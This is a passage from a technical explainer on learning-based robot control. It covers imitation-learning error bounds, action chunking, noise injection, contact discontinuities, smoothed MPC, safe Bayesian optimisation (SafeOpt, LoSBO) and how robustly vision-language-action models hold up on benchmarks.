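This worst-case result shows that smoothness and stability of the expert's loop do not by themselves guarantee good imitation, but it does not show that a typical robot task resembles systems A and B.

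### Policies that escape the bound

Each restriction on simple policies is necessary for the proof. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem, which with their growth factor set to 1.2 has the next state ±1.2x + u. The sign is fixed but unknown. A smooth policy that uses only the current state fails for at least one of the signs, but several other policies work:

- A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings x to zero within two steps, whichever sign is right. If the first input has the wrong sign, x becomes 2.4 times as large before the next one cancels it.
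- A policy with a memory can work out the sign from the result of its first input.
- A policy can toss a coin at every step to choose between the two inputs. After ten steps, the chance that x is still nonzero is about one in a thousand, although x would then be very large.
- A deterministic policy without memory can switch between the inputs depending on how far x is from zero. The switching distances get closer and closer together towards zero, so the policy is not smooth there.

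These tricks work only because there are so few possible systems, but they suggest one reason why some methods that roboticists already use succeed. *Diffusion policies*, for example, generate an input by gradually removing noise from random numbers, so their randomness can depend on the state. They did better than ordinary behaviour cloning on the construction from the proof. But randomness is not a complete solution. For a broad class of random policies with a smooth average, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of execution error either grows exponentially with H or shrinks more slowly than the training error as data accumulate.

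### Action chunking

*Action chunking* is a more general way to avoid the bound. The policy observes the state once, outputs the next ℓ inputs, and applies them all before observing the state again. If the dynamics are open-loop stable, deviations have time to fade between observations, whereas a policy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying them. This is an exception to control engineers' usual advice against running a machine without feedback.

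Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove this under three conditions:

- The true dynamics are open-loop stable.
- The policy that produces the chunk has a Lipschitz constant of L.
- The chunk is what this policy would do in some simulated system, and the two form a stable closed loop.

If the chunks are long enough, the squared execution error (how far states and inputs stray from the expert's) is at most a constant times the squared training error, regardless of H. The simulated system does not have to resemble the real one, because its stability serves only to make the later inputs in a chunk depend less and less on the state at the start.

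The required length follows from the definition of incremental stability. Suppose C and ρ are the same for the real dynamics and the simulated closed loop. A deviation at the start of a chunk is then multiplied by at most

Cρ^ℓ + ℓLC²ρ^(ℓ−1)

by the end. With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and L = 3, this first drops below 1 at ℓ = 20. A policy ten times as steep needs ℓ = 32. The length grows only logarithmically with L, and because this is a worst-case calculation, shorter chunks may be enough in practice.

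Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. They trained policies on 100 expert runs with full state information. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Predicting many inputs but executing only the first helped much less, so the benefit did not come mainly from learning to plan ahead. The policy's outputs in this task were target positions for the hand, which a fast built-in controller then tracked. According to Zhang and colleagues, such a controller makes the system that the policy controls open-loop stable. On a simulated running robot without this stability, chunking severely harmed performance.

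Later work casts doubt on how often the stability condition holds. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to the inputs in twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether their effects grew or shrank over the rest of the chunk. The effects clearly shrank in only a few states. Among the states with a measurable trend, growth was common, and letting the policy replan after the error rarely turned growth into clear decay. Chunking improves performance on many such tasks, so open-loop stability probably does not fully explain its benefit.

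*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for smooth, deterministic dynamics in general. Over H steps, errors can grow like 2^H if the policy uses the current state, and chunks of k inputs reduce this to the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and chunks of eight, the reduction is from about 10³⁰ to 10¹², which is still too large for a useful guarantee. A policy without chunks achieves the same reduction if it chooses every input from an older state.

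### Unstable dynamics and data beside the expert's path

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for machines that are unstable without control. The expert and dynamics are still smooth and together form a perfectly stable closed loop. For every learning method, however, the family contains at least one problem on which the execution error is at least a constant times the smaller of 2^H · εₙ and 1. This includes methods that return random, discontinuous or history-dependent policies, so chunking cannot avoid the bound. The theorem needs many state variables, at least 30 for a run of 20 steps. In one dimension, the tricks with the unknown sign still work.

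No degree of smoothness in the expert replaces data around its path. A bound on second derivatives limits how quickly the expert's response can change between states, but it does not determine how the expert responds to a deviation absent from the demonstrations. The experts in systems A and B are both linear, so their second derivatives are zero, yet they respond in opposite directions.

Behaviour cloning can succeed if the demonstrations already include such deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues call a distribution of states *well-spread* if the logarithm of its density changes at a bounded rate over a convex region, and few states lie outside the region or near its edge. Suppose the expert's states are well-spread at every step after the start, the expert's loop is incrementally stable, and both policies are smooth. If the training error is small enough, the execution error is then at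 most proportional to H times the training error, plus a term for the states near the edge. This holds even if the dynamics are unstable without control. The factor multiplying the training error also grows with the square of the number of state variables, but it is no longer exponential in H.

An expert who performs the task well may rarely deviate, so engineers can create deviations by *noise injection*. While the expert controls the machine, a program adds random noise to each input before the machine executes it. The recording contains the resulting states and the expert's intended inputs. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) traces this idea to DART, a 2017 method by Laskey and colleagues. A single push to x = 0.1 would distinguish system A from system B, because the expert would respond with −0.12 in A and +0.095 in B (apart from the term in y).

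Zhang and colleagues give a guarantee for a version in which half of the runs have noise and half do not. They assume that the expert's closed loop is incrementally stable and that the dynamics and both policies have bounded second derivatives. Then the squared execution error is at most proportional to

(H/σ²) × the squared training error on the mixed data

where σ is the size of the noise, up to a limit that depends on the smoothness. The noise does not have to push the machine in every direction. A wrong input from the learned policy affects the machine through the same motors as the noise does, so the noise mostly explores the directions in which errors would grow.

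The recordings have to contain the intended inputs, because a policy trained on the noisy ones learns the noise as well. On the simulated running robot, training on noisy inputs was catastrophic at a noise level where training on intended inputs improved performance. The runs without noise also matter, because nonlinear dynamics make noisy runs drift away from the expert's normal path. With noisy runs alone, the squared execution error in some cases cannot fall below the order of σ⁴, no matter how well the policy fits, so doubling the noise makes this floor 16 times higher. With both kinds of run, more noise is better up to the limit, as the tests on the running robot also showed.

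The established alternative to noise injection is DAgger, which repeatedly runs the learned policy and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. On the running robot, noise injection did about as well as DAgger without running the learned policy during data collection. On a simulated humanoid, noise injection was more reliable.

Adding noise to an expert's commands can be unpleasant for a human operator, and Zhang and colleagues note that it may be unsuitable for delicate manipulation. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) therefore adds noise to the recorded states afterwards instead. It matches the noise to the learned policy's failures and generates paths from the noisy states back to the expert's path. *Beyond Validation Loss* describes training a model on the demonstrations to generate new pairs of observations and actions. It also lists a 2024 method that computes corrective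 actions by assuming that the dynamics are locally continuous. Such methods replace some of the missing demonstrations with assumptions about what the expert or the machine would do near the recorded states.

When the expert is a program, as with the altitude drone, the engineer can compute its input at any state, so the data don't have to follow the expert's path. But an MPC policy can change abruptly where a constraint becomes active, and a Lipschitz constant and bounded second derivatives may then both be unavailable unless the engineer smooths the program before copying it.

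## When the system or the controller is not smooth enough

The smoothness assumption can fail because the function jumps, or climbs so steeply that every valid Lipschitz constant is too large to be useful. This is usually easy to notice because a correct bound is very large. The assumption can also fail when the function is smooth enough but the engineer uses a Lipschitz constant smaller than the true one. This failure is more dangerous because the resulting bound is wrong but looks reasonable.

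### Impacts and friction

Contact between solid objects is the main source of jumps in robotics. Bianchini, Halm and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions*, study a mass that falls on flat ground and does not bounce. Their simulator advances in time steps of length Δt. If gravity alone would carry the mass below the ground within a step, the simulator instead picks the velocity that leaves the mass exactly at ground level:

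- without contact, next velocity = velocity − 9.81 × Δt
- with contact, next velocity = −height / Δt

The second line has a slope of 1/Δt, which is 200 for a time step of 5 milliseconds. If the mass is falling at 2 metres per second from a height of 10.3 millimetres, it does not reach the ground within the step, and its next velocity is −2.05. From 5 millimetres the next velocity is −1, and from ground level it is 0. One centimetre of height therefore changes the next velocity by 2 metres per second. Halving the time step doubles the slope to 400, which is awkward because engineers prefer short time steps for accuracy. In continuous time the velocity jumps, so no finite constant exists.

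Dry friction can also cause a jump. Suppose a 1-kilogram box stays still under any push of up to 6 newtons, but friction drops to 5 newtons once the box slides. A push just above 6 newtons accelerates the box at about 1 metre per second squared, so after two seconds it has moved about 2 metres.

The error bound from earlier sections adds the error at a recorded point to L times the distance from that point. During contact, the engineer can still measure the first term, but the second becomes large. If the learned model is smooth, its error changes about as steeply as the impact itself, so L is about 200 and the bound allows an error of 0.2 metres per second at a distance of one millimetre. To reduce this to 0.05 metres per second, every height the mass passes through would have to be within a quarter of a millimetre of a recorded height. The planner LMTD-RRT requires an error constant below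 1, so it could not certify any plan that touches the ground.

More data cannot remove a continuous model's error at a true jump. If the velocity jumps by 2 metres per second, the model must be wrong by at least 1 metre per second right beside the jump, because it cannot be close to both sides. The average error may still be small, since the large errors are confined to a thin region around the jump, but a walking robot passes through that region with every step.

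### Stiff contact makes models harder to learn

Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured how much this hurts in practice. They simulated throws of a 10-centimetre cube in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that treats contact roughly like a stiff spring with a damper. A cube that lands on a corner tips one way or the other depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass is on, so two nearly identical throws can end very differently. Parmar and colleagues trained neural networks on throws simulated at three levels of stiffness. In an average throw, the cube sank up to 12 millimetres into the floor at the stiffest level and up to 40 millimetres at the softest.

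Networks trained on 5,000 throws of the stiffest cube predicted its motion over a third of a second less accurately than networks trained on 50 throws of the softest cube predicted that cube's motion. Measurement noise made hard landings somewhat harder to predict, but most of the difficulty came from learning. When Parmar and colleagues started the exact simulator from the same noisy measurements, its position error was 4.3% of the cube's width at the stiffest level and 2.9% at the softest. The learned models' errors were at least ten times larger.

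They attribute this to a bias in the usual training methods toward the smoothest curve through the data. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, strengthens this bias. Their search for the best training settings selected a little weight decay for the two softer cubes and none for the stiffest.

The stiffest level was close to MuJoCo's default but still far softer than most real objects, which deform too little to see. Parmar and colleagues therefore question whether results from simulators with default contact settings carry over to real robots. Practice has changed since 2021, and according to Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning with large amounts of simulated data now handles many non-smooth systems. As mentioned in the first section, however, model-free reinforcement learning has no intrinsic guarantee.

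### Soft ground, separate modes and implicit models

The simplest fix is to smooth the dynamics by modelling the ground as a spring, as MuJoCo does. The softened dynamics have a moderate Lipschitz constant, so all the earlier bounds apply to them. But these bounds hold only for soft ground. The difference between soft and real ground becomes part of the model error, and it is steep and large at impact.

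Another option is to fit a separate model for each *contact mode*, defined by which points touch and whether each sticks or slides. Within one mode the dynamics are usually smooth, so the error bound holds for a new point if the nearest recorded point is in the same mode. But each mode needs its own data, and there can be many modes. A robot hand with 20 possible contact points, each open, sticking or sliding, has about 3.5 billion combinations (3²⁰), although geometry rules many of them out. Parmar and colleagues note that methods of this kind had only handled a few modes. The engineer also has to know which mode applies. If the height measurement is off by a millimetre just before touchdown, either of two models could apply, and a safe plan has to allow for both.

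Learning only the error of a physical model was the best way to reduce L in smooth systems, but it can make the problem worse here. If the physical model has the ground at the wrong height, the learned part has to cancel a jump in the wrong place and add one in the right place. Parmar and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that such corrections solve the problem.

Bianchini and colleagues instead change what the model learns. Their *implicit* model includes the ground's push on the mass during a time step, λ, as an unknown. Three conditions connect λ to the motion: the ground never pulls, it never pushes from a distance, and the mass never ends a step below ground. For each recorded step, training looks for the push that explains the recorded velocity while violating these conditions as little as possible:

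loss = the smallest value, over all λ, of (velocity error)² + (violation of the conditions)/ε

Suppose the model's ground is one millimetre too high. An ordinary loss then sees a velocity error of 0.2 metres per second, or 0.4 with half the time step. The implicit loss can use the true push, which leaves no velocity error, only a millimetre of penetration, however short the time step. For the falling mass, Bianchini and colleagues calculated that their bound on the test loss needs over a hundred times less data to reach the same value. (This compares theoretical bounds. They did not measure the errors of trained models.)

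The number ε sets the trade-off. If it is large, the model may allow pushes from a distance or a mass that sinks into the floor. If it is tiny, the loss becomes steep again, like the ordinary loss. The implicit loss makes the ground easier to find, but the impact is still just as steep, so a small loss guarantees less than a planner needs. It ensures only that each measurement lies close to some point on the model's graph, possibly one at a slightly different height. With a slope of 200, a model whose graph passes within a millimetre of the measurement can still predict a velocity that is wrong by 0.2 metres per second.

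### Obstacles that force a policy to jump

A policy may have to be discontinuous even if the dynamics are perfectly smooth. Suppose a robot has to drive past a pillar, and experts pass it on whichever side is closer. If the learned policy is continuous, the robot's path depends continuously on its starting point. From the far left the robot passes the pillar on the left, and from the far right it passes on the right. As the starting point moves from left to right, the place where the robot draws level with the pillar also moves continuously from left to right. For some starting point, that place must be inside the pillar, unless there are starting points from which the robot never draws level, for instance because it stops in front of the pillar. A policy that always gets past safely must therefore be discontinuous.

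Collecting more data near the dividing line does not make the error bound small. Suppose the expert steers 30 degrees left on one side of the line and 30 degrees right on the other. If the nearest recordings are at a distance b on either side, the steering changes by 60 degrees over a distance of 2b, so L is at least 30/b. Ten times denser data makes b ten times smaller but the minimum L ten times larger, so the product L·b is at least 30 degrees however dense the data is.

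Averaging conflicting demonstrations causes a different problem. Suppose two experts start from the same spot and one steers 30 degrees left, the other 30 degrees right. A policy fitted with the squared error learns the mean of the two and drives straight at the pillar, although both demonstrations were safe. If 70% of the experts go left, the policy steers 12 degrees left, which may still not be enough to avoid the pillar. The failure comes from the error at the recorded points, not from a lack of smoothness or proximity, since the distance to the data is zero. No policy that assigns one input to each state can match both recordings, so the error for at least one of them is 30 degrees or more, and this shows up in the training error.

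An engineer can avoid the conflict by keeping only the demonstrations that pass on one side, but routes that start on the other side will then be longer. Random policies, like the diffusion policies in the previous section, can pick one side instead of averaging, but the guarantees for smooth policies do not apply to them.

### Smoothing a predictive controller

MPC policies often have kinks, a milder defect. For a linear system with linear limits on states and inputs, each set of active limits has its own linear formula for the control input, and the policy consists of these pieces joined at their edges. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2023) shows a policy with 261 pieces for a system with only two state variables and one input. Such a policy has a Lipschitz constant, but its slope jumps at every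 edge, so its second derivatives have no bound.

Some imitation guarantees need that bound. In the one that Pfrommer and colleagues use, γ is the factor by which the closed loop can magnify an error in the input, and M is a limit on how fast the slope of the policy changes. The imitator has to match the expert's inputs on the expert's own runs to within

1 / (16γ²M)

The imitator must also match the expert's slopes to within 1/(4γ). Under a few further conditions, the machine's distance from the expert's path then never exceeds 8γ times the input error. At a kink, M is infinite, so the permitted error is zero and the guarantee is empty. In practice, the closed loop can become unstable if the expert switches to a different formula at an edge and the imitator does not.

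The engineer can round off the kinks before recording demonstrations, but a rounded policy differs from the original. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that every smoothing method trades smoothness against closeness to the original. The proof uses the function L|x|, whose slope jumps from −L to L at zero, and a smooth version that stays within ε of it. At x = ±3ε/L the original is 3ε, so the smooth version is at least 2ε there, while at zero it is at most ε. It must therefore fall by at least ε and rise by at least ε again within a distance of 6ε/L, so its slope has to change at a rate of at least L²/(9ε) somewhere. With L = 2, γ = 2 and a smoothing error of 0.1, the imitator must match the smoothed expert to within 0.0035, and reducing the smoothing error to a tenth of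 that value requires a fit ten times as accurate.

*Randomised smoothing* replaces the expert's input with the average of its inputs at many randomly shifted states. In general it achieves the best possible trade-off up to a constant, but it can destroy stability. Pfrommer and colleagues give the example of a system with next state 2x + u and an expert that applies u = −2x, limited to between −1 and 1. The expert brings any small x to zero in one step. Heavy smoothing averages inputs of −1 and 1, so the input goes to zero everywhere and x doubles at every step. Much lighter smoothing can also cause instability. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 1, the smoothed policy is about −0.77x near zero, and x grows by 23% per step. Randomised smoothing can also violate limits on the state, and it has to run the slow MPC program many times for each training point.

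Pfrommer and colleagues propose *barrier MPC* instead. It removes each hard limit and adds a cost of −η·log(remaining room), which rises without bound as the plan approaches the limit. Suppose a controller would ideally apply the input a, but the motor's limit is 1. Ordinary MPC applies the smaller of a and 1, with a kink at a = 1. Barrier MPC minimises

½(u − a)² − η·log(1 − u)

With η = 0.01, the smoothed controller applies 0.9 when a is 1 and 0.99 when a is 2. Smoothing changes the input most near the kink, and the input never reaches the limit. With η = 0.0001, the error at the kink drops to 0.01, but the magnitude of the second derivative there rises from 2.5 to 25.

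In general, the error of barrier MPC is at most on the order of √η. The controller's slope is always a weighted average of the slopes for different sets of active limits, so it is never steeper than the steepest of them. The 2024 paper proves that in one direction, which depends on the active limits, the trade-off between error and smoothness is the best possible up to a constant. In the 2023 experiments, Pfrommer and colleagues trained networks on 20 to 50 demonstrations from the system with 261 pieces. When the experts were heavily smoothed, networks that copied barrier MPC followed their expert more closely than those that copied randomised smoothing.

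The theory covers linear systems with linear limits and cannot extend to the pillar. A barrier cost is high at the pillar and lower on either side, so the best path still jumps from one side to the other. Smoothing can round off a kink, but it cannot remove this jump, because no continuous policy can always get past an obstacle.

### Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant

The engineer can also limit how steep the learned function is. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each number. If that function has a slope of at most 1, the layer stretches distances by no more than its matrix does. Multiplying the stretch factors of all layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the network, so three layers with factors of at most 2 give a constant of 8. The engineer can enforce a limit on this product by rescaling the matrices during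 training. The product is often much larger than the network's true constant, so the limit may make the network flatter than necessary. Schoellig and colleagues list Lipschitz limits among the kinds of structure that allow deterministic error bounds and stability proofs for neural network models.

The limit prevents a network from oscillating between data points, which would make the error steeper than the dynamics, but it does not make the dynamics less steep. For example, when a network with a limit of 10 has to learn the falling mass, the true velocity changes by 2.05 metres per second over about a centimetre, while the network's prediction can change by only 0.1. The network must therefore be wrong by almost 1 metre per second somewhere in that centimetre, however much data it has. A policy whose limit is below the expert's constant has the same problem, as the previous section showed.

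### SafeOpt and the wrong norm

When a usable constant exists, the engineer still needs a number that is large enough. The best evidence on what happens otherwise comes from *safe Bayesian optimisation*, which tunes a controller's settings by trying them on the real machine. Each setting x has an unknown performance f(x), and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold h. Every trial should be safe, including the early ones. Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. It starts from at least one setting that the engineer knows to be safe, and then repeats four steps:

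1. It fits a Gaussian process to the trials so far and computes the band μ ± βσ, whose lower edge is ℓ.
2. It adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is distance.
3. Within the safe set, it finds the settings that might be the best and those that might help to enlarge the set.
4. It tries the most uncertain of these on the machine.

Proximity is built in because each new setting has to be close to one that is already safe. The weak point is β, which depends on an assumed limit B on the RKHS norm of f, as an earlier section explained. Fiedler and colleagues found that all the implementations they knew of set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4 instead of deriving it from B.

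Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with β = 2, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. With the theoretical β and the correct norm of 10, no run tried an unsafe setting. With the theoretical β but an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs did, even though the formula was supposed to limit such runs to 1%. These counts match the worst case among 100 test functions, and the averages are much lower. The table also includes LoSBO, their proposed replacement for SafeOpt. Final performance is on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

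| | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

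A norm that is too low makes the band too narrow. The true performance can then lie below ℓ, so step 2 can admit unsafe settings. The algebra is still correct and every trial is still close to earlier ones, but the inequality that the rest of the argument depends on is false. An engineer could not detect this from the performance column, since the two unsafe versions of SafeOpt did better than the two safe ones.

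With the norm doubled as a precaution, more than two thirds of the runs could not start because the band was so wide that the algorithm found nothing to explore. This happened in 30% of runs even with the correct norm.

### LoSBO

LoSBO stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It keeps most of SafeOpt but no longer uses the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. After a trial at x with measured performance y, it adds x′ to the safe set if

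y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. This is the lower side of the cone from the section on error bounds. The proof takes two steps. The true performance at x is at least y − E. Moving to x′ lowers it by at most L·d(x, x′), so f(x′) is at least the left-hand side, and therefore at least h. Since the first settings are safe and every later trial comes from the safe set, all trials are safe.

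For example, suppose the threshold is 1, the measured performance at x is 2, the measurement error is at most E = 0.1, and L = 3. LoSBO may then move up to 0.3 away from x. The Gaussian process only guides the search within the safe set, so a poor choice of β can waste trials but not make them unsafe. If L and E are valid, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

The comparison in the table is somewhat biased in LoSBO's favor. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test function itself, by finding its steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%, which an engineer can't do when the function is unknown. If the true constant in the example were 6 instead of 3, the performance at a distance of 0.3 could be as low as 0.1, and LoSBO would try that setting without any warning. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores enough to find the best setting it could safely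 reach, although it explored well in the tests.

### Whether a Lipschitz constant is easier to know

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that LoSBO replaces one unknown number, the RKHS norm, with two, the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound. They consider a Lipschitz constant about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. They agree that guessing the norm is unsafe. In one of their tests, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the guess was 1 and did not find the optimum in the available trials when the guess was 25. Their own algorithm still uses the norm but estimates it from data (see "Testing the smoothness assumption").

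They also point out that performance tends to be least smooth where safety is at stake. For example, a system's state might be multiplied at every step by a number a that depends on the controller's settings. If the state starts at 1, then after 100,000 steps it is almost zero for a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 for a = 1.0001. A tiny change in the settings can thus turn excellent performance into dangerous failure, and a constant that covers both sides of a = 1 is huge. Tokmak and colleagues therefore estimate separate norms for small regions around the trials.

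This second point is less of a problem for LoSBO than it may seem. If performance is continuous, the rule needs L to be valid only among safe settings. Along the straight line from a tried setting to a new one, performance must reach h before it can fall below it, and every setting up to that point is safe. If h is set at a reasonable level of performance, it excludes settings close to instability. If performance can jump, as it may when a small change in a walking robot's settings makes its foot catch on a step, this argument fails along with the rest.

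Engineers can relate a Lipschitz constant to things they know, which is the argument for using it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether the result is reliable. Their paper appeared before the objection, so it is not a direct answer. They know of no way to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a bound on an RKHS norm. Trials on the machine cannot replace prior knowledge in either case, because those trials would already have to be safe.

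This argument is convincing for a quantity like air drag, where a formula gives the slope directly. It is weaker for the performance of a whole closed loop, which depends on the settings in complicated ways. A simulation can provide slopes, but they depend on how it models the physics. If the simulated ground is softer than the real floor, for example, the resulting L may be too small.

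## When the controller leaves its training data

A learned controller makes larger errors away from its training data, and these errors can push it further away. One line of algebra shows when this cycle dies out and when it may not.

### How error and distance feed each other

Suppose a robot follows a path that runs through recorded states, and let d be its distance from the path. With an exact model, the controller would shrink d to ρd in each step. The learned model is off by at most e at recorded states, and its error has a Lipschitz constant of L. Some recorded state is at most d away (counting only states, for simplicity), so the model's error adds at most e + L·d to the deviation. The next deviation is therefore at most

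(ρ + L)·d + e

The table applies this rule repeatedly to a robot that starts exactly on the path, with ρ = 0.8 and e = 0.01.

| Steps | Bound on d if L = 0.1 | L = 0.2 | L = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 26 |

If ρ + L is below 1, the bound levels off at e/(1 − ρ − L), which is 0.1 in the first case. If the sum is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, and a better fit at the recorded states helps little. Halving e halves every number in the last column, but the bound still reaches the original values about 14 steps later.

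The planner LMTD-RRT corrects the whole predicted deviation in one step, which corresponds to ρ = 0. The bound then levels off at e/(1 − L), which is the radius that the planner's trusted domain must exceed.

These numbers are an illustration, and a growing bound does not prove that the robot diverges. With L = 0.25, a deviation d grows to 1.05d if the error always points away from the path, but shrinks to 0.55d if the error always points towards it, in which case the robot returns faster than with an exact model. The error may also stop growing at some distance. If it never exceeds 0.1, the deviation stays below 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, whatever L is.

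A bound that levels off can be wrong too. In the first column, L = 0.1 has to be valid up to a distance of 0.1 from the path. If the true error is steeper beyond 0.05, the robot can reach that steeper region before the bound levels off.

The rule also assumes that the path runs through the data. This may stop being true if a new controller visits states that the old one never reached, an optimiser selects inputs for which the model is wrong, or the environment changes.

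### A new controller visits new states

A policy trained by imitation can leave its training data because the demonstrations cover only the expert's runs, and the policy's own errors can take it elsewhere. This also happens when the expert is a program that computes optimal paths. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design*, trained networks to land a simulated quadrotor, described by 12 state variables, in 16 seconds. The objective penalized control effort and distance from the desired final state. A solver computed the best path from each of 500 random starting points, and a network learned to reproduce the control inputs along these paths.

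Earlier studies had found that such networks can control badly even when their error is small on both training and held-out test data. Here, the network's average cost on 200 new starting points was 16.4 times the optimum. In one example the cost was 3,296, compared with an optimal 6.3. The new starting points came from the same distribution as the training ones, so the quadrotor began each flight in conditions similar to those in training and moved away from the training paths as its errors added up.

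Zhang and colleagues fixed this by changing which states the data contained. They let the network fly for 10 seconds, computed new optimal paths from wherever the quadrotor ended up, and used them to replace the training data for the last 6 seconds. After retraining, they did the same at 14 seconds. The average cost fell to 3.7 times the optimum and then to 1.17 times, although the final network trained on no more data points than the first.

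The whole procedure required 1,500 computed paths. A network trained on 1,500 ordinary optimal paths had a cost 2.15 times the optimum, and methods that chose harder starting points had costs between 1.45 and 1.94 times the optimum. DAgger, which labels states from the network's entire flight, did about as well as the new method with 500 paths per round. With 300 paths per round, DAgger's ratio was 1.50, compared with 1.34 for the new method. The first network flies so badly that the states it reaches late in the flight are of little use as training data, so Zhang and colleagues extend the flights gradually.

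Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, studies a network that assists a conventional controller instead of replacing it. The simulated system resembles a stiff exoskeleton joint:

next angle = 1.05 × angle + 0.15 × angle³ + input + noise

During data collection, the conventional controller swung the joint 0.3 radians in each direction. At that angle the cubic term is 0.004, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.025. A small network then learned to compensate for what the controller had left uncorrected, with a mean squared error of 0.0001. When Lippi froze the network and commanded a much larger swing, the joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

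The larger swing would have taken the joint beyond its data even without the new policy, so the policy was not the only cause of these failures. The quadrotor experiment is better evidence of the policy's effect. In the 36 runs that stayed stable, Lippi's network reduced the tracking error from 0.20 to 0.12.

Lippi also analyses behaviour close to the intended path, where slightly wrong network parameters shift the path by a limited amount. This is much like the rule above with L = 0, where a constant error of 0.01 leads to a deviation of 0.05. But the shift can carry the system into a region where the neglected cubic term matters.

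Lippi's remedy is to let the network keep learning while it runs, which reduced the tracking error to 0.0044. But with the wrong learning rate, the error was larger than with no network. Learning too slowly gave an average error of 0.71, and learning too fast without a limit on each update gave 19.3.

### Optimisers find the model's mistakes

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to pick a plan whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the lowest of them will be about 6.8. With only 10 plans it would be about 8.5, so a more thorough search makes the chosen plan's prediction less accurate. Herceg and Antunes (2026) call this the optimiser's curse in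 *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* and note that it is closely related to overfitting.

In control, the largest errors are usually far from the data, so the optimiser tends to lead the machine there. Suppose the altitude drone's log contains only thrusts between 5 and 15 newtons, and the fitted model overestimates the lift at 20. A planner that has to climb quickly with little thrust will choose 20 newtons because of this error. If the model underestimated the lift, the planner would avoid 20 newtons and the error would do no harm. A test on randomly chosen thrusts would count both errors equally.

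In *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, Kang (2022) shows this with a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop to a target. The controller used a learned model and had to stay where the training data were dense. When the required density was too low, the controller exploited the model's errors and the robot fell over. When it was too high, the robot stood still. At densities in between, the robot hopped to the target. The ordinary planner in the earlier comparison with LMTD-RRT also exploited its model's errors.

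### Small changes in a robot's surroundings

Moving a camera can take a controller outside its training data, even if it has never left that data before. The best evidence comes from *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many models now succeed in over 95% of attempts.

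These tests stay very close to the training data. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) measured the target object's starting position in one group of ten tasks. It was always within 4.8 millimetres of a starting position from the training demonstrations, and in six of the tasks it never changed.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the tasks at a time, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the layout of the objects and the wording of the instruction. Layout changes include moving the target and adding other objects. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on the same benchmark. The first three rows of the table are from the 2025 study and the rest are from the 2026 study.

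| Success rate (%) | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's start | Layout | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 75.9 | 89.0 |

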